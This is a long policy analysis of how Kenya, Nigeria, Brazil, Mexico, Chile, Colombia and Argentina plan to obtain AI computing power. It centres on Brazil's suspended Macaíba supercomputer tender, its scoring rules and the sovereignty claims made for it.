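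Kenya plans to "enhance data residency requirements", which keep certain data on servers inside the country. It also wants to classify data collected in Kenya, regulate access to it and control its movement across borders.

Such rules could clash with the plan for cloud credits. Suppose a Kenyan health start-up receives credits from a large American provider and wants to fine-tune a model on patient records. Hawkins and colleagues found no large provider renting out accelerators in Kenya. If the residency rule covered patient records, the start-up could not send them abroad, so it could not use its credits for this work. It would need a suitable, affordable cluster in Kenya.

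Kenya's government could avoid much of this by restricting only sensitive data, and its plan to classify data suggests it may do so. A start-up working with public Swahili text could then still rent GPUs anywhere. Kenya also wants to harmonise data laws across East Africa to allow secure transfers between countries, which would make it easier for several governments to share one machine.

Kenya could also let a foreign company run a data centre in the country. This would satisfy a rule that data be stored locally, but an American operator would still have to answer warrants under the US CLOUD Act. The government's fears about foreign data centres are partly about who owns them, which a data residency rule doesn't address.

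Residency rules can also serve industrial policy. AUDA-NEPAD's experts had warned that African data centres need enough customers, and a law that requires banks, hospitals and ministries to store data locally would provide some of them. If local hosting costs more than the foreign service they would have chosen, those customers pay the difference.

Nigeria's debate has moved in this direction since the draft. FMCIDE had pointed to the Data Protection Act of 2023, which covers transfers of data abroad. *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that a Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill appeared in 2025. The bill's title suggests that its sponsors want payment for the use of Nigerian data as well as control over it.

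### The presidents' race in 2026

On 12 May 2026, African leaders met in Nairobi for the Africa Forward Summit, where AI was at the centre of the discussion. *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026) reports that African AI policy had been about ethics, digital literacy and help for start-ups a few years earlier, but that governments were now discussing cloud infrastructure, control over data, regional computing capacity and models in local languages.

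The written strategies suggest that the change began earlier. Infrastructure was already the first pillar of Nigeria's August 2024 draft and Kenya's March 2025 strategy, and both governments wanted models in local languages. More recently, heads of state have taken up the subject, and some projects have become larger and more commercial.

In 2024, Nigeria's communications ministry (FMCIDE) wanted national centres that would give researchers and start-ups affordable computing time. The *National Cloud Investment Strategy* (2026), from the national IT development agency (NITDA), aims to make Nigeria "the preferred destination" for cloud infrastructure, hyperscale data centres and sovereign compute. O'Grady (2026), in *Nigeria Launches an Ambitious National Digital Cloud Policy*, reports a target of $750 million in private investment within 24 months. The aim is to host computing and data for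 West Africa and the wider continent. Meiza, a Nigerian news site, describes a further proposal, the Nigeria Digital Triangle, which is a network of hyperscale data-centre clusters that NITDA is developing with the International Data Centre Authority.

The Nigerian state is also investing through its sovereign wealth fund, NSIA, which is backing the KASI Hyperscale Data Centre. NSIA calls KASI the country's first "AI factory", an industry term for a data centre built to train and run AI. KASI will rent out GPU time and storage to banks, telecoms companies, hospitals, universities and government bodies. BusinessDay's *NSIA backs KASI to position Nigeria in global AI infrastructure race* presents it as a way to rely less on foreign cloud companies. If Nigerian owners keep control, KASI could give the country compute that is both located and owned domestically, though the GPUs would still be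 designed abroad.

A commercial data centre differs from what FMCIDE first proposed. Investors need paying customers, and a university department that cannot afford to rent GPUs in Europe may not be able to afford them in Lagos either. The government could solve this by reserving or subsidising some computing time for research. But paying customers give the operator a reason to keep the machines running after the launch, which is hard to do with publicly funded supercomputers when budgets are short.

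Electricity may limit the new plans before money does. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) reported in August that the suspension of a flagship Kenyan project had exposed the gap between hyperscale ambitions and what African grids can supply. It argues that control over power, minerals and governance will matter more to African AI than computing power. It also puts Africa's share of the world's data-centre capacity at 0.6%. The African Union's figure of 1.8% was a share of sites, so African data centres are probably much smaller than average, although the two figures come from different sources and years.

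If investors put all of Nigeria's $750 million investment target into AI clusters, they could install about 15,000 accelerators, at an assumed $50,000 each including a share of the building and equipment. At the earlier rate, these would draw roughly 34 megawatts. Under the rule in the 2024 draft, more than 17 megawatts of that would have to come from outside the national grid. Supplying that share with solar power alone would take about 86 megawatts of panels, plus batteries for the night.

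## What is Brazil buying under its AI plan?

Brazil's AI plan lists a price for nearly every action, unlike the Kenyan, Nigerian and Egyptian strategies. The Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (PBIA) covers 2024 to 2028 and totals R$23 billion, about $4 billion at the July 2024 exchange rate. Its most prominent purchase is a supercomputer for AI. The government announced a tender for it in August 2026, but the foundation running the tender suspended it on 29 October without opening any bids.

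### The plan of July 2024

Brazil's National Council for Science and Technology (CCT) considered its proposed AI plan, *IA para o Bem de Todos* ("AI for the Good of All"), on 29 July 2024. CCT held six workshops with 300 participants and received more than 300 suggestions from its members. The plan has five axes: infrastructure and AI development, training, public services, business innovation, and regulation. It also lists 31 quick projects, such as software that transcribes remote medical consultations for the public health service.

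More than half of the R$23 billion, R$12.7 billion, is loans, which become investment only if someone borrows the money. Grants from the national science and technology fund (FNDCT) supply R$5.6 billion, and another R$2.9 billion depends on each year's federal budget. CCT compared the plan with public programmes abroad, including R$14 billion in France and R$18 billion in the United Kingdom. Those programmes cover different periods and purposes, so Brazil's higher total doesn't show that it is spending more.

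Business innovation takes R$13.8 billion, while infrastructure and AI development gets R$5.8 billion. These are the main actions that bear on compute:

| Action | Budget, 2024–2028 (R$ million) | Target set in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputer | 1,800 | World's top five within five years |
| Regional supercomputing centres | 125 | More capacity at five centres within two years |
| High-speed links between centres | 52 | All centres connected by 2028 |
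| Equipment and data centres for research institutions | 250 | 25 projects in five years |
| Supercomputer nodes and AI chips | 765 | Accelerators within two years; two full racks within three |
| Sharing infrastructure with developing countries | 50 | 30 joint projects by 2028 |
| Clean energy and cooling for data centres | 500 | 42 projects in five years |
| National AI software | 293 | A complete set within 12 months |
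| Portuguese data and language models | 1,100 | A robust model within 12 months |

The national cloud falls under public services. In that category, CCT allotted R$1.4 billion to data infrastructure and promised to store public data in a "sovereign cloud".

The budgets for the computing actions did not change when the proposal became policy, but the sources of money did. In 2024, CCT expected Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, and FAPESP, São Paulo's research funding agency, to help pay for the supercomputer. An April 2025 funding table on gov.br, the federal government's website, lists FNDCT grants as the source of the whole R$1.8 billion. With a single source, the buyer does not have to negotiate with several funders, but the supercomputer depends on one federal fund.

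CCT included "technological and data sovereignty" among the plan's ten premises. It argued that Brazil depends on other countries for critical AI components and needs language models trained on national data because foreign ones don't capture its culture and language well enough. But CCT did not try to exclude foreign companies. One of the quick projects pays for GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft coding assistant, at the state bank Caixa, and CCT's examples of promising AI work in Brazil include several partnerships with OpenAI.

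Brazil also planned to share compute with other countries. The R$50 million for sharing infrastructure would help researchers in Latin America, the Caribbean and Africa use Brazilian machines, and a separate R$100 million would fund 100 joint research projects with those regions. These are small sums, but the African Union's strategy and the national strategies of Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt contain no comparable budget for sharing compute with other countries.

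### From the top five to the top ten

CCT wanted to upgrade Santos Dumont, a supercomputer at the national scientific computing laboratory (LNCC) in Petrópolis, until it reached the top five of the TOP500 list. TOP500 ranks computers by their speed on a mathematical problem that uses 64-bit numbers. In June 2024, a machine in Finland held fifth place with about 380 petaflops.

LNCC had already arranged a much smaller upgrade. In March 2024 it agreed to pay Eviden, a subsidiary of the French group Atos, $19.4 million for another 17 petaflops, according to LNCC's *Expansão do Supercomputador Santos Dumont*. DCD's *Brazil’s National Scientific Computing lab completes upgrade of Santos Dumont supercomputer* (2025) reports that the work was finished by July 2025 and raised the machine's speed to 18.85 petaflops. That is about 5% of the speed needed for fifth place a year earlier.

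Vilela (2026), in the government news agency's *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, gives a higher figure for Santos Dumont, 27 petaflops, and calls it the most powerful machine in Brazil. The figures may differ because one is theoretical peak speed and the other is measured speed. Petrobras claims to lead Latin America in computing capacity, and has added a R$435 million supercomputer called Harpia for oil exploration. Its claim and Vilela's could both be true if Petrobras is counting all its machines together.

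In August 2026, the government announced a new 7,200-petaflop machine, planned for Macaíba, near Natal in the north-eastern state of Rio Grande do Norte. Lusa's *Brazil* (2026), a report by the Portuguese news agency, describes the aim as ranking among the world's top ten machines for AI processing capacity. The government had lowered its target rank and changed the measure from 64-bit arithmetic to AI performance.

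According to Vilela's figures, the new machine would be about 270 times as fast as Santos Dumont, but he does not state the numerical precision for either speed. The tender's technical terms require accelerators that support 16-bit numbers and list 4-bit and 64-bit support only as desirable. Recent Nvidia chips run at least four times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a machine that reaches 7,200 petaflops at 4 bits could be a quarter of the size of one that reaches it at 16 bits.

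The power supply and budget give a better idea of the machine's scale. The site can supply 3 megawatts to the machine, including its storage and network, which is enough for about 2,350 H100s at the power draw Syed and colleagues used. Lusa converts the budget to about €165 million. At the $50,000 per accelerator assumed earlier for Nigeria, that would buy between 3,000 and 4,000 accelerators, but the supplier must also cover five years of support from the same money. An H100 peaks at roughly one petaflops on 16-bit numbers, so 2,350 of them would reach about a third of the announced speed. Newer chips could close the gap because they do more work per watt, but each one also tends to cost more and draw more power. The finished machine will probably have a few thousand accelerators at most.

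This would still be a great improvement for Brazilian universities. But it could be in the world's top ten only if the ranking left out private clusters, since the American company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 with 100,000 H100s.

### One American machine and one Chinese?

On 12 August, Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026) reported that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had changed his plans and would buy two AI supercomputers, one American and one Chinese. The package announced on 20 August contained two projects. Lusa puts its total value at R$2.2 billion, while Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026) puts it at R$2.5 billion.

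| | Macaíba | Rio de Janeiro |
|---|---|---|
| Public body in charge | LNCC | RNP, the national research and education network |
| Supplier | To be chosen by tender | Huawei and iFlytek |
| Public money | About R$1 billion | R$1.276 billion over five years |
| Announced speed | 7,200 petaflops | – |
| Planned start | Late 2027 | July 2027 |
| Other aims | Training; research partnerships | A national language model; a "sovereign" set of AI software |

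The report was right about the Chinese half. Huawei's partner, iFlytek, is a Chinese company known for speech recognition and language models. The United States put both companies on its Entity List in 2019, which restricts what American companies may sell them. The Rio project gets more public money than Macaíba, although part of it is for models, software and research.

The tender does not require an American supplier, so the American half was only an expectation. The terms allow "GPUs, NPUs, etc.", and NPU is Huawei's term for its AI chips. Nvidia was among the favourites, according to a report in the newspaper Folha de São Paulo cited by LatinNews.

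The software requirements may help Nvidia. Many of the programs listed as examples are Nvidia products, including CUDA, a communication library and tools for speeding up inference. A bidder may offer an equivalent, but faces disqualification if it can't prove that the equivalent does the same job, works with the rest of the software and performs at least as well. A company selling Nvidia hardware could avoid having to prove much of this.

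Buying from two rival powers could protect Brazil if either cut off sales. If Washington blocked further chip sales, RNP could keep expanding with Huawei hardware, and if Beijing did so, LNCC would still have Macaíba. But the two machines would need different software, so neither could easily take over the other's work. The protection also depends on neither power punishing Brazil for dealing with the other. American officials might attach conditions to a sale of Nvidia chips because of Huawei's role in Rio. And because the tender is open, a Chinese supplier could win Macaíba too, which would leave Brazil reliant on Chinese suppliers for both machines.

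The government announced two longer-term projects on the same day. One is to develop chips based on RISC-V, a set of basic processor instructions that anyone may use without a licence fee. Instituto Eldorado, a research institute in Campinas, will lead the work with partners in Barcelona. Vilela reports that development is estimated to take 10 to 15 years. In 2024, CCT had hoped to develop accelerators in two years.

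The other project is the "Brazilian Cloud", a domestic alternative to the large foreign providers for storing and processing data. The public services ministry, the industrial development agency, the national development bank (BNDES) and Serpro, the state data-processing company, signed an agreement to structure the project, which Lusa describes as a public-private partnership. The partners still have to design the service before anyone can build it or move data to it.

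### How the tender works

FACC, a foundation that supports LNCC, is buying the Macaíba machine for the laboratory. The money comes from the FNDCT through Finep, the federal innovation agency. FACC's *Termo de Referência* (2026), which directors of both organisations signed on 19 August, estimates the cost at R$959 million. FACC would pay a third when it signs the contract, a third on final acceptance of the machine and the rest a year later.

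One company must supply the accelerators, 50 petabytes of shared storage, networking, software, installation and at least five years of support. It must also train Brazilian engineers, provide 1,200 hours a year of mentoring from its senior researchers, and run a programme to train 1,000 AI specialists in three years. (The science minister, Luciana Santos, spoke of 5,000 people in five years.) Queiroz (2026), in *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*, notes that FACC does not allow consortia. The rule makes one company clearly responsible, but it may keep out groups whose members each have only some of the skills.

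The technical score depends mostly on MLPerf, a standard set of tests for AI computers. Bidders measure how quickly their system trains and fine-tunes language models, how many tokens it produces when serving users, and how much electricity it needs. In the original terms, these tests and a storage test made up 80% of the technical score, delivery time 15% and mentoring 5%. The best bidder on each criterion gets full marks and the others get a proportional share.

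FACC sets no minimum result for the AI tests. The scoring favors the best machine offered but does not guarantee the 7,200 petaflops the government announced. If only one company bid, its own results would set the standard, so it would get full marks for almost any performance.

The original terms combined the technical score with a price score:

Final score = 0.70 × technical score + 0.30 × price score

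Price score = 100 × lowest price ÷ bidder's price

FACC later issued a correction that kept the technical weight at 70%, gave 20% to local production and cut the weight of price to 10%. To earn the local production points, bidders must show they follow the Processo Produtivo Básico (PPB), a government list of manufacturing steps that a company must carry out in Brazil. According to Queiroz, the correction doesn't clearly explain how to turn PPB documents into a score.

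Suppose that compliance earns all 20 points and non-compliance earns none. Bid A is for an imported machine, and bid B is for a slightly slower and more expensive one assembled in Brazil:

| | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Technical score | 90 | 85 |
| Price | R$800 million | R$950 million |
| Price score | 100 | 84.2 |
| Local production score | 0 | 100 |
| Final score, original rules | **93.0** | 84.8 |
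| Final score, revised rules | 73.0 | **87.9** |

The correction reverses the result because price can now earn at most 10 points, so no discount could make up for a lack of local production. If two machines were equally good, FACC would have to choose the one assembled in Brazil, however much more it cost, as long as FACC considered the price acceptable.

The correction also changed the rules on early access. The original terms gave the supplier 90 days from signing the contract to provide a similar system with at least 5% of the final capacity, so Brazilian teams could start training models before the full machine arrived. Queiroz (2026), in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*, reports that the supplier now has 180 days and may use a remote system, including a cloud service or one at the manufacturer's site. The documents don't clearly require that system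 to be in Brazil.

FACC moved the opening of bids from 8 October to 4 November. On 29 October, it cancelled the November session to consolidate the technical specifications and set no new date. Once it republishes the documents, it must give companies 35 working days to prepare bids, so republication on 7 December would put the deadline in late January 2027.

Queiroz found that the technical terms required a performance guarantee of 10% of the contract's value, while the draft contract required 5%, a difference of about R$48 million. The terms allowed 520 days for delivery but gave no points for delivery after 360 days, and the correction left it unclear how to score bids offering delivery between 360 and 520 days. FACC also asked for software covering "self-aware" AI and "theory of mind", which no supplier could demonstrate in an acceptance test.

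The delay makes the planned start in late 2027 very unlikely. If FACC signed a contract on 1 March 2027 and the supplier took the full 520 days, the machine would arrive in early August 2028 and would still have to undergo acceptance tests. Even if delivery took only 360 days, it would not arrive until February 2028.

### How sovereign would the machine be?

FACC justifies the purchase largely on grounds of sovereignty, arguing that foreign computing infrastructure raises costs, limits the capacity available to Brazilians and may create dependence in a strategic field. Santos told Vilela's agency that Brazil does 60% of its processing abroad and would now be able to do it at home. One machine with a few thousand accelerators can't handle most of a country's computing, but it could run some of the most sensitive or expensive research.

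In a presentation on government cloud services, Roncaratti (2025) divided sovereignty into control over who can access data, control over how the system runs, and technological autonomy. FACC's terms are strong on data access. The supplier may not send any data about users or their work to outside servers without documented permission, and it must comply with Brazil's data protection law. Early access is the weak point, because if the supplier provided it through an American cloud company, data on that system could be subject to warrants under the US CLOUD Act, even though the finished machine would be on a Brazilian site under Brazilian control.

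FACC also asks for considerable control over operations. The supplier cannot update software remotely without approval, and it must grant permanent licences for the programs that run the machine. FACC will reject any bidder that can't show that users can move a model trained on the machine to another company's hardware. Together with the training, these terms would help LNCC keep the machine running for a while if a foreign government ordered the supplier to leave, but LNCC would still need replacement parts and security fixes from abroad.

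The purchase falls furthest short on technological autonomy. As Queiroz points out, PPB compliance shows that a company did certain manufacturing steps in Brazil, but foreign companies can still design and control the accelerators. A supplier could import finished accelerators, mount them in servers at a Brazilian factory and collect the points for local production. The factory would gain work and experience, but Brazil would be no closer to making the accelerators itself or to getting more of them if an exporting country refused to sell.

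In an optional clause, FACC asks the supplier to share the designs of at least two earlier generations of its servers, so that Brazilian engineers could later build machines around accelerators from different manufacturers. This could make it easier to switch suppliers. Under the original terms, bidders who agree are supposed to earn extra points under criterion 8, but criterion 8 in the scoring table is delivery time. Unless FACC fixes the error, bidders have little reason to offer their designs.

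Almost every country depends on foreign chips, so it would be unfair to dismiss the machine for using them. Unlike renting GPUs abroad, Macaíba would give Brazil a publicly owned machine on its own territory, with staff who know how to run it. FACC's stated aim of reducing dependence on foreign computing infrastructure is realistic. The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's AI supercomputer tender, decoded* (2026) describes a bigger ambition, a machine "free of any single supplier". FACC's terms don't deliver that, because a single company would supply the whole system and support it for at least five years.

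### Delivery and the 2026 election

*PBIA Working Group Launches Action Monitoring Dashboard* (2025), from the science ministry (MCTI), reports that 25 of the plan's 54 long-term actions had delivered results by November 2025 and another 15 had begun. That leaves 14 not started more than a year into the plan.

The count probably overstates progress. The agencies that carry out the actions report their own progress, and "results" can range from an open call for proposals to a finished machine. One of the ministry's two examples is the Santos Dumont upgrade, which LNCC had arranged four months before CCT proposed the plan. Some early deadlines have also passed. CCT wanted a Portuguese language model and a complete set of national AI software within 12 months, but in August 2026 the government was still presenting both as aims of the Rio project.

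The delays pushed the Macaíba contract past the presidential election. Lula faced Flávio Bolsonaro, a right-wing senator and son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, in a run-off on 25 October. After the first round, The Brazilian Report called the senator the "heavy favorite". The next presidential term begins on 5 January 2027, probably before FACC can choose a supplier.

Lula chose the site and announced the machine himself, so his re-election would favour the purchase. Bolsonaro's programme took no position on it, according to Queiroz, and a government under him could drop or redesign the project at little cost while no contract exists. Queiroz found no evidence that FACC delayed the tender for electoral reasons, but he expects the uncertainty to affect bidders, who might raise their prices to cover the risk of delays or seek reassurance about funding.

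A signed contract would make the purchase harder to abandon, since the supplier would already have a third of the money, but the project could still lose its funding. Although Finep's funding agreement runs until August 2030, under FACC's terms payments to the supplier stop if the funder discontinues the project for any reason.

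## What do other Latin American strategies ask for?

Mexico, like Brazil, is planning a large public supercomputer. Chile, Colombia and Argentina rely more on private companies. Chile wants foreign data-centre operators to give its researchers access to their machines, Colombia plans to encourage very large data centres, and Argentina offers investors tax breaks and light regulation.

| | Mexico | Chile | Colombia | Argentina |
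|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main policy | Plan México | AI policy to 2031; data centre plan, 2024–2030 | National AI policy, 2025–2030 | Investment regime of 2024 |
| What is scarce | Capacity for large public and scientific problems | "Sovereign" computing power for AI | Public and private computing capacity | Investment |
| Machines | Coatlicue supercomputer | National AI supercomputing; access to private data centres | Regional computing centres; hyperscale data centres | Private data centres |
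| Public money | About 6 billion pesos ($327 million) | Up to $7 million per supercomputing project | 479 billion pesos ($116 million) for 106 actions of all kinds | Tax relief |
| Dates | 24 months from November 2025 | First access agreement by 2027 | Most computing plans due by 2026 or 2027 | – |

### Coatlicue

Mexico's government announced a supercomputer called Coatlicue on 26 November 2025. The science ministry's *Comunicado 48/2025* (Secihti, 2025) describes a machine with 14,480 GPUs and an estimated speed of 314 petaflops. Mexico's fastest existing supercomputer runs at 2.3 petaflops (Fortune, 2025). The ministry expected to spend about 6 billion pesos of public money, or $327 million (IntelliNews, *Mexico to build $327mn supercomputer as it races to close AI gap*, 2025), and to have the machine running within 24 months.

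Much of the planned work is conventional scientific computing and data analysis. El Economista's *La supercomputadora Coatlicue estará en la unidad Zacatenco del IPN* (2026) lists better weather forecasts, estimates of water supplies and the search for oil by Pemex, the state oil company. Vazquez's *Coatlicue ya tiene casa* (2026) reports that the tax authority wants to go through 41 billion invoices to find companies that issue false ones. Secihti also plans to use the machine to develop advanced AI systems, support start-ups and sell computing time to companies. The sales are meant to cover their own costs, so paying customers and researchers may compete for time.

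Secihti presents Coatlicue as a step towards "technological sovereignty", but did not name a chip supplier in its announcement. Two days later, El Economista reported that Intel wanted to take part. Whoever wins the contract, the accelerators will almost certainly be designed abroad, as they will be in Brazil.

Mexico also depends on Spain for the early stages. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center is training the Mexican staff who will run Coatlicue, and since March 2026 Mexico has used Barcelona's MareNostrum 5 supercomputer to improve its weather models, which will move to Coatlicue when it is ready. This is a sensible way to start, because Mexican teams can build software and skills before their own machine arrives. But one project may conflict with the aim of sovereignty. A Mexican team in Barcelona is already working with the tax authority on false invoices, and if it uses real tax records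 on Spanish machines, Mexico is sending abroad the kind of data that Kenya wants to keep at home.

The project is running late. Construction was due to start in January 2026, according to The Dallas Express. In June, Radio Red's *Arranca proyecto de la supercomputadora “Coatlicue”* reported that work would start in August and take two years. In October, the government was still studying the soil and arranging permits for the site, a campus of the research centre Cinvestav in the Zacatenco area of Mexico City. Vazquez reports that the state electricity company and the grid operator had agreed to help secure the power supply. If construction began in December 2026 and took two years, Coatlicue would be ready about a year later than Secihti first planned.

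The institutions that will share the machine have moved faster. *México apuesta por el supercómputo y la IA con nuevo clúster científico* (Toribio, 2026) reported that universities, public research centres and the federal government formally created a national cluster for high-performance computing and AI in June 2026. Secihti wants Coatlicue to lead this cluster.

### What 314 petaflops means

Brazil's planned machine in Macaíba has an announced speed of 7,200 petaflops, about 23 times Coatlicue's. Two months after Brazil announced it, Jorge Luis Pérez, the Mexican official in charge of digital infrastructure, said that Coatlicue would be the largest supercomputer in Latin America and that the next largest had about a fifth of its capacity. He may have been leaving out other machines that hadn't been built. The announced speeds don't show which machine would be faster, because neither government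 stated the numerical precision.

It is possible to make a good guess for Coatlicue by dividing its speed by its number of GPUs:

314 petaflops ÷ 14,480 GPUs ≈ 0.022 petaflops per GPU

An Nvidia H100 peaks at about 1 petaflops on 16-bit numbers and about 0.067 petaflops on 64-bit numbers. Mexico's figure is almost certainly for 64-bit arithmetic, because 0.022 petaflops per accelerator would be very slow for a modern chip at 16 bits. 64-bit arithmetic would also suit a machine for weather models and oil exploration. Brazil's figure is almost certainly for 16-bit or shorter numbers, because a 3-megawatt site could not power a 7,200-petaflops machine at 64 bits.

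If Coatlicue's GPUs were H100s, their combined 16-bit peak would be about 14,000 petaflops, roughly twice Brazil's announced speed. At the rate Syed and colleagues used, they would draw about 18 megawatts before cooling, six times what the Brazilian site can supply.

The number of GPUs may be wrong, though. Mexico's budget comes to about $22,600 per GPU, which also has to cover the servers, storage and network. At the $50,000 per accelerator assumed earlier for Nigeria and Brazil, the same money would buy about 6,500 GPUs. MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona also has a peak speed of 314 petaflops, but it has only 4,480 GPUs. Mexican officials may have used it as their model and miscounted the GPUs, although this is speculation.

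| | Accelerators | Announced petaflops | Rough 16-bit peak, in petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coatlicue, as announced | 14,480 | 314 | 14,000 |
| Coatlicue, with as many GPUs as MareNostrum 5 | 4,480 | 314 | 4,400 |
| Macaíba, if its speed is for 16-bit numbers | A few thousand | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Macaíba, if its speed is for 4-bit numbers | A few thousand | 7,200 | 1,800 or less |

The first two rows assume H100s, but Mexico may buy other chips. The rows still show that either country could end up with the better machine for AI.

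IntelliNews calls Coatlicue seven times as powerful as Pegaso, a Brazilian supercomputer that The Dallas Express lists at 42 petaflops, but neither outlet states a precision. Pérez gave Coatlicue's speed as 314 billion operations per second, which is a million times too low. UNAM (2026), Mexico's largest university, was clearer when it set out to buy a much smaller cluster in April. It asked for at least 3 petaflops in "double precision (FP64)", which means 64-bit numbers, so bidders and the public know what the university is buying.

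### Chile's bargain with data-centre companies

Chile is one of the region's leaders in AI. The science ministry's AI policy to 2031, *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”* (MinCiencia, 2025), credits the country with the fastest internet in Latin America and some of the region's best AI research. But it reports that Chile lacks "sovereign" high-performance computing for AI, meaning computing power of its own.

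MinCiencia wants private, public and mixed investment in high-performance computing, along with regular forecasts of demand. This would not require Chile to own the machines. The ministry leaves the details to a later action plan.

A separate document, MinCiencia's *Plan Nacional de Data Centers*, covers 2024 to 2030 and includes AI campuses, a shared cloud service for the state and computing power for research. Overall, it aims to make Chile a regional hub by promoting investment, according to the OECD's *National Data Centers Plan (PDATA)* (2026).

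According to a summary by the Chilean law firm Carey, the plan also asks international companies that operate in Chile to guarantee Chilean research institutions access to advanced computing in return. The government hopes for at least one agreement on priority access by 2027, and at least two joint projects with companies and universities between 2028 and 2030.

This could get researchers good machines without the government having to buy or maintain them. But the target doesn't specify an amount of computing time, so Chile could meet it with an agreement for a handful of GPUs. The government also has much more to bargain with before a company builds its data centre, because a company that still needs land, permits and a grid connection has a reason to offer researchers a generous share.

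Chile is also putting public money into computing infrastructure. In November 2024, the state development agency Corfo invited bids to build and run a national supercomputing service for AI. Mediabanco (2024) reported that the funding would come from lithium revenue and that Corfo's head, José Miguel Benavente, said the project would promote Chile's technological independence. Corfo would cover up to 80% of the costs, with a limit of $7 million per project, according to UNCTAD's *Investment Policy Monitor*.

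If a project received the full $7 million and found the other 20% elsewhere, it would have $8.75 million. That would buy about 175 accelerators at $50,000 each, with nothing left for staff or electricity. Training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch, as in the Egypt example, would take all of them about four months. Fine-tuning the same model for one language, as in the Swahili example, would take them less than an hour, even allowing for some inefficiency. So Chile's grant is useful for researchers who want to adapt existing models, but too small for a university group to train large ones routinely.

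### Colombia plans to plan

Colombia's national economic policy council, CONPES, approved the *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* on 14 February 2025. The policy contains 106 actions to 2030 and costs about 479 billion Colombian pesos, which Access Partnership's *Access Alert* converts to $115.9 million. That is about a third of the cost of Coatlicue, and an average of $1.1 million per action. The actions cover schools, ethics, data and much else besides compute.

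CONPES finds that both the public and private sectors lack computing capacity. Its evidence is mainly Colombia's position in international rankings, including 65th of 193 countries for data and infrastructure in a 2023 index of government AI readiness. In diagnosing the shortage, it describes a problem of weak infrastructure and does not discuss who owns the machines or makes the chips.

The council assigns four main tasks on compute:

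- The president's office is to assess what the public sector needs and write a plan for paying for it, including partnerships with companies, by 2027.
- The communications ministry is to design and carry out a national strategy for AI computing infrastructure by 2030, with enough capacity for large models.
- The same ministry is to create regional data and computing centres by 2027.
- The science ministry is to find a way to enable or speed up the construction of hyperscale data centres by 2026, using renewable energy and as little water as possible.

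The policy gives more detail than the African Union's strategy about who should carry out these tasks and by when. But three of the four tasks are to produce another strategy or plan, and none includes a target number of accelerators. Gustavo Petro, who signed the policy as president, left office in August 2026, so his successor's government will have to do much of the work.

More compute would not help many Colombians unless they could also get online. Among the poorest fifth of households, 63% had no fixed or mobile internet in 2023, compared with 7% of the richest fifth. CONPES puts internet access ahead of computing capacity in its list of infrastructure problems, much as Kenya does.

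### Latam-GPT and regional cooperation

Latin American institutions have already built a large language model together without owning a large computer. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) launched the model, Latam-GPT, in February 2026. It is adapted from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1. Universities, libraries and other organisations from across the region contributed text and expertise. CENIA trained the first version on Amazon's cloud with a total budget of about $550,000, mostly from CENIA and CAF, a regional development bank.

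The budget is plausible. If the team trained the model on 300 billion tokens, the rule of thumb from the first section gives:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

At the speed assumed earlier, this would take about 87,500 H100-hours, or roughly $260,000 at $3 an hour. Failed runs and smaller experiments would add to the cost. This is a lot for one university department but very little for a group of governments, and less than a thousandth of Coatlicue's budget.

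Latam-GPT's partners pooled their data and expertise, while an American company supplied the machines. The project is therefore good evidence that countries can cooperate on a model, but little evidence that they could share a supercomputer. Sharing text is easier because partners don't have to give anything up, whereas governments sharing a supercomputer have to agree on who hosts it, who pays for the electricity and whose jobs run first. CENIA plans to train later versions on a machine at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile, so the project may still have to settle some of these questions.

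Renting was cheap partly because Meta had already trained the original model. Latin American developers would need far more computing power if companies stopped publishing strong models that anyone can adapt.

CENIA also produces the Latin American AI Index, which it now publishes with ECLAC, the United Nations' economic commission for the region. In the 2023 edition, Colombia scored 30.55 out of 100 for computing infrastructure and came seventh of the 12 countries covered. According to CONPES, this score measures the number of supercomputers and how much businesses use cloud services.

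Neither measure shows how much AI computing power a country controls. A count of supercomputers ignores their size, as the Oxford census did with GPU regions. Cloud use can raise a country's score even if its businesses rent everything from American companies abroad, so the dependence that some governments want to reduce may improve their scores. Chile came first in the overall index that year, but MinCiencia cites the same index as evidence that the country lacks sovereign computing power.

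Regional diplomacy has focused more on ethics and representation than on computing hardware. In October 2023, Latin American and Caribbean governments signed the Santiago Declaration at a summit convened by Chile, UNESCO and CAF. Ministers met again in Cartagena, Colombia, in August 2024 and in Montevideo, Uruguay, that October. MinCiencia sees the declaration as a way for the region to present a common position on AI. The ministry complains that rich countries have dominated the debate over the principles that will govern AI. The African Union makes a similar complaint about international negotiations.

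### Argentina and the case for foreign investment

Argentina's government does not treat foreign ownership of compute as a problem. President Javier Milei wants to attract technology companies with light regulation, plentiful energy and a cold southern climate, which makes data centres cheaper to cool. In December 2024, he announced a nuclear energy plan partly meant to supply AI data centres.

The main incentive is an investment regime called RIGI, which Congress approved in 2024. Projects worth at least $200 million can get a lower income tax rate, relief from import duties and a promise that tax, customs and currency rules will stay stable for 30 years. The import relief matters for AI because imported chips and servers make up much of the cost of a data centre.

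The best-known proposal is Stargate Argentina. In October 2025, OpenAI and the Argentine company Sur Energy announced a letter of intent for a data centre in Patagonia that could cost up to $25 billion and use up to 500 megawatts. At the rate Syed and colleagues calculated for an efficient new building, 500 megawatts could power more than 300,000 H100s, over 20 times the number of GPUs announced for Coatlicue. The letter does not oblige either company to build anything, and Sur Energy would still need financing, chips and a firm commitment from OpenAI to use the data centre.

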